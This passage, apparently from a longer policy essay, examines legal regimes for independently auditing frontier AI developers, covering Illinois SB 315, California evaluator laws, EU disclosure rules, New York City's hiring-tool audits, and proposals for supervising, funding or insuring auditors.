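Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The law requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. It applies this rule to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that AVERI, which Miles Brundage leads, had endorsed the bill.

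The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, which are published policies on how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous abilities. If a framework counted a response as harmful only when it scored above 0.9, an auditor could confirm that the developer used 0.9 in every test without asking whether 0.5 would have been more accurate. The audit can therefore help establish whether the developer ran its tests as stated, but it may not show whether they were well calibrated.

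The auditor's report must describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information reviewed, assess the developer's internal controls, and explain any material failure to comply. It must also name the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. The developer must publish a summary and an appropriately redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

The developer may redact a published document to protect its own trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The auditor's trade secrets are not among the grounds, so an auditor couldn't use this provision to black out a description of its grader merely because a rival might copy it. But the act doesn't specify how detailed the description of methods must be, so an auditor might satisfy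 it with a paragraph that never mentions a grader.

The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted report, and the redactions still apply if they ask for access. They may therefore know no more about the method than the public does, which makes it hard for them to supervise auditors. The act exempts the full report and the auditor's working papers from freedom-of-information requests, which implies that these agencies might obtain either. The developer must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a model, plus five years, which would preserve the evidence for a later dispute.

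The auditor can see unredacted documents and anything else reasonably necessary for its work, but the developer can restrict note-taking and copying and can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. The judges in *Pickett* doubted that an expert could review a large program under similar restrictions. An auditor checking grading software would face the same problem, though one reading policies and meeting notes would have less trouble.

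The developer chooses and pays the auditor, though neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", but the audit provisions don't create a licence for auditors or a programme to inspect their work. According to the law firm McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, developers face civil penalties if they fail to get an audit or publish the required documents.

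| Layer | Canadian guide | International network's guide | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Publish what the test measures and why the metric suits it | Define what the test measures before running it | Describe the audit's methods |
| Questions | Describe them, but withhold dangerous items and much of the set | Consider keeping questions or answers private | No specific rule |
| Grader | Publish its equation or code, or its prompt and model version | Document it and compare it with human judgements | No specific rule |
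| Calibration | Report human checks and likely errors | Check the grader for bias and calibration | No specific rule |
| Raw results | Publish confidence intervals, and share successful attacks only with trusted parties | Keep full logs of the model and grader | Describe the nature of the information reviewed |
| Conflicts of interest | Publish the evaluator's ties to the developer | No specific rule | Report them, with a ban on financial interests |

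The voluntary guides cover graders and calibration in the most detail, while the binding law leaves both layers to whatever counts as good auditing practice.

### California and the European Union

Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors in September 2026. SB 813 sets standards for "independent verification organizations", which would employ evaluators, and AB 1405 creates a registry of evaluators. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him by November on whether to set standards for an adequate audit and whether to require embedded evaluators.

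Outsiders can use a registry to see which organisations do audits, and standards for those organisations can keep out some that are unfit, but neither establishes that a particular grader works. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state assembly member who supported both laws, pointed out another weakness: evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they assess.

The European Union had the most complete reporting rules of any government in the survey by Staufer and colleagues. Its AI Act and a draft of its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI called for disclosure on all six subjects in the audit card and all three accompanying principles. None of the other five sets of government rules covered more than two of these nine items. But the researchers recorded only whether the rules required or recommended disclosure, not how much detail an auditor had to give.

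According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. That means the test should be sound in itself, its results should hold in real conditions, and someone else should be able to repeat it. A reader who can't see the grader has to trust that the developer or auditor met these requirements.

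Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* notes that the code sets out when developers need an independent assessment. The code also expects developers to give evaluators "appropriate" access, but leaves much of the meaning of "appropriate" to be settled in practice. interface's *Position Statement* asks the EU's AI Office to accredit and oversee assessors. The statement argues that developers would share more with assessors they trusted to protect commercial secrets. Supervision would then benefit the auditors' work as well as the public.

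### New York City's hiring-tool audits

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools under Local Law 144, which it passed in 2021. The city prescribes the formula for measuring bias. An auditor divides the share of one group that the tool selects by the share of the group it selects most often:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{highest selection rate of any group}}.$$

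If a tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 240 of 1,000 women, the selection rates are 30% and 24%, and the women's rate divided by the men's is 0.8. The calculation uses no secret grader, so anyone with the published rates can check it.

Outsiders can't check the applicant records behind the rates. If the employer's data left out 200 of the women the tool had rejected, the selection rate for women would rise to 240 out of 800, or 30%, and the ratio would be 1.0. The auditor could apply the formula correctly and still report a misleading result. An inspector would need the applicant records to notice the omission, but could examine them without publishing anyone's name.

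The audit can show that a tool selects fewer women than men, but not whether it selects the people best suited to the job. The law's simple published formula makes the arithmetic easy to check, but the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites the law as a warning, because it appears to have been too narrow in scope to change employers' behaviour much.

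### Supervising auditors instead of publishing their methods

Supervisors could examine the evidence that the Illinois and New York rules leave out. An inspector with access to an auditor's files could run the auditor's grader on labelled responses, read the cases near the cut-off and count the discarded runs. Brundage and colleagues argue that many safety details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them. The experts interviewed by Staufer and colleagues partly support this, saying that policymakers mostly read evaluation reports at a high level and that other evaluators make more use of them.

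Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed American companies. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Unlike one-time accreditation, this arrangement would let the body review how an auditor had carried out a particular audit.

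*Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, from the non-profit Fathom, proposes a plan that relies more on competition, in which the government would set safety outcomes and license expert organisations to verify them. Fathom argues that governments can't keep up with the technology and that companies can't be trusted to grade their own work. The licensed organisations would develop the technical criteria themselves. Outsiders would need to see those criteria, because a goal such as "does not help users build weapons" can be tested strictly or leniently.

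Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that such a market would reward speed and low cost over safety. His main example is the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. The government had certified them, but banks paid for their ratings and could take their business to a more compliant competitor. The agencies gave the highest ratings to packages of loans that turned out to be much riskier than those ratings implied, and any penalties came years later.

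An auditor's incentives depend on how often a supervisor catches bad work and how much the auditor then loses. Suppose an auditor gains $500,000 by going easy on a client, and a supervisor has a 10% chance of finding out. The expected penalty exceeds the gain only if the penalty is more than $5 million. Scholl notes that the accountants of FTX, the failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined $745,000. A fine of that size would deter this auditor only if the supervisor had at least a 67% chance of finding out.

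Losing a licence would hurt an auditor far more than a fine, but the threat deters only if auditors believe it. Scholl notes that governments have avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few competitors. AI auditing could have the same problem from the start, since few organisations can test the most advanced models and many of them are small. Frequent inspections would help, because a supervisor that catches most bad audits early can rely on smaller penalties.

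A supervisor could also weaken auditors' incentive to be lenient by changing who chooses and pays them. Tech Policy Press warns that small assessors can become financially dependent on the companies they assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit and fund these assessors. If that body also assigned auditors to developers, a developer couldn't replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one.

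The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that insurers risked their own money on each assessment. An insurer that has to pay for a grader's mistakes has a good reason to find out whether the grader works. But an insurer's liability is usually capped, and one that would pay at most $1 billion has no direct financial reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one. The insurer might also keep its method secret, in which case outsiders would see the price of the insurance instead of a grade.

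Supervising auditors cannot fix an audit that examines the wrong things, because a supervisor might confirm that an auditor fully met a standard even when the standard is weak. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed scheme could overlook the most important sources of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people". The center's companion article, *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), adds that evaluations often fail to measure what assessors want, and that people still disagree about which risks matter most.

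Protecting companies is most dangerous if certification also reduces their legal liability, as it would under the licensing plan that Scholl criticises. Someone harmed by a certified chatbot might then have to challenge a certificate based partly on a grader they had never seen, much like Corey Pickett with TrueAllele. A law that reduces liability for certified companies should also let a court or its appointed expert inspect the grader, its calibration and the record of runs.
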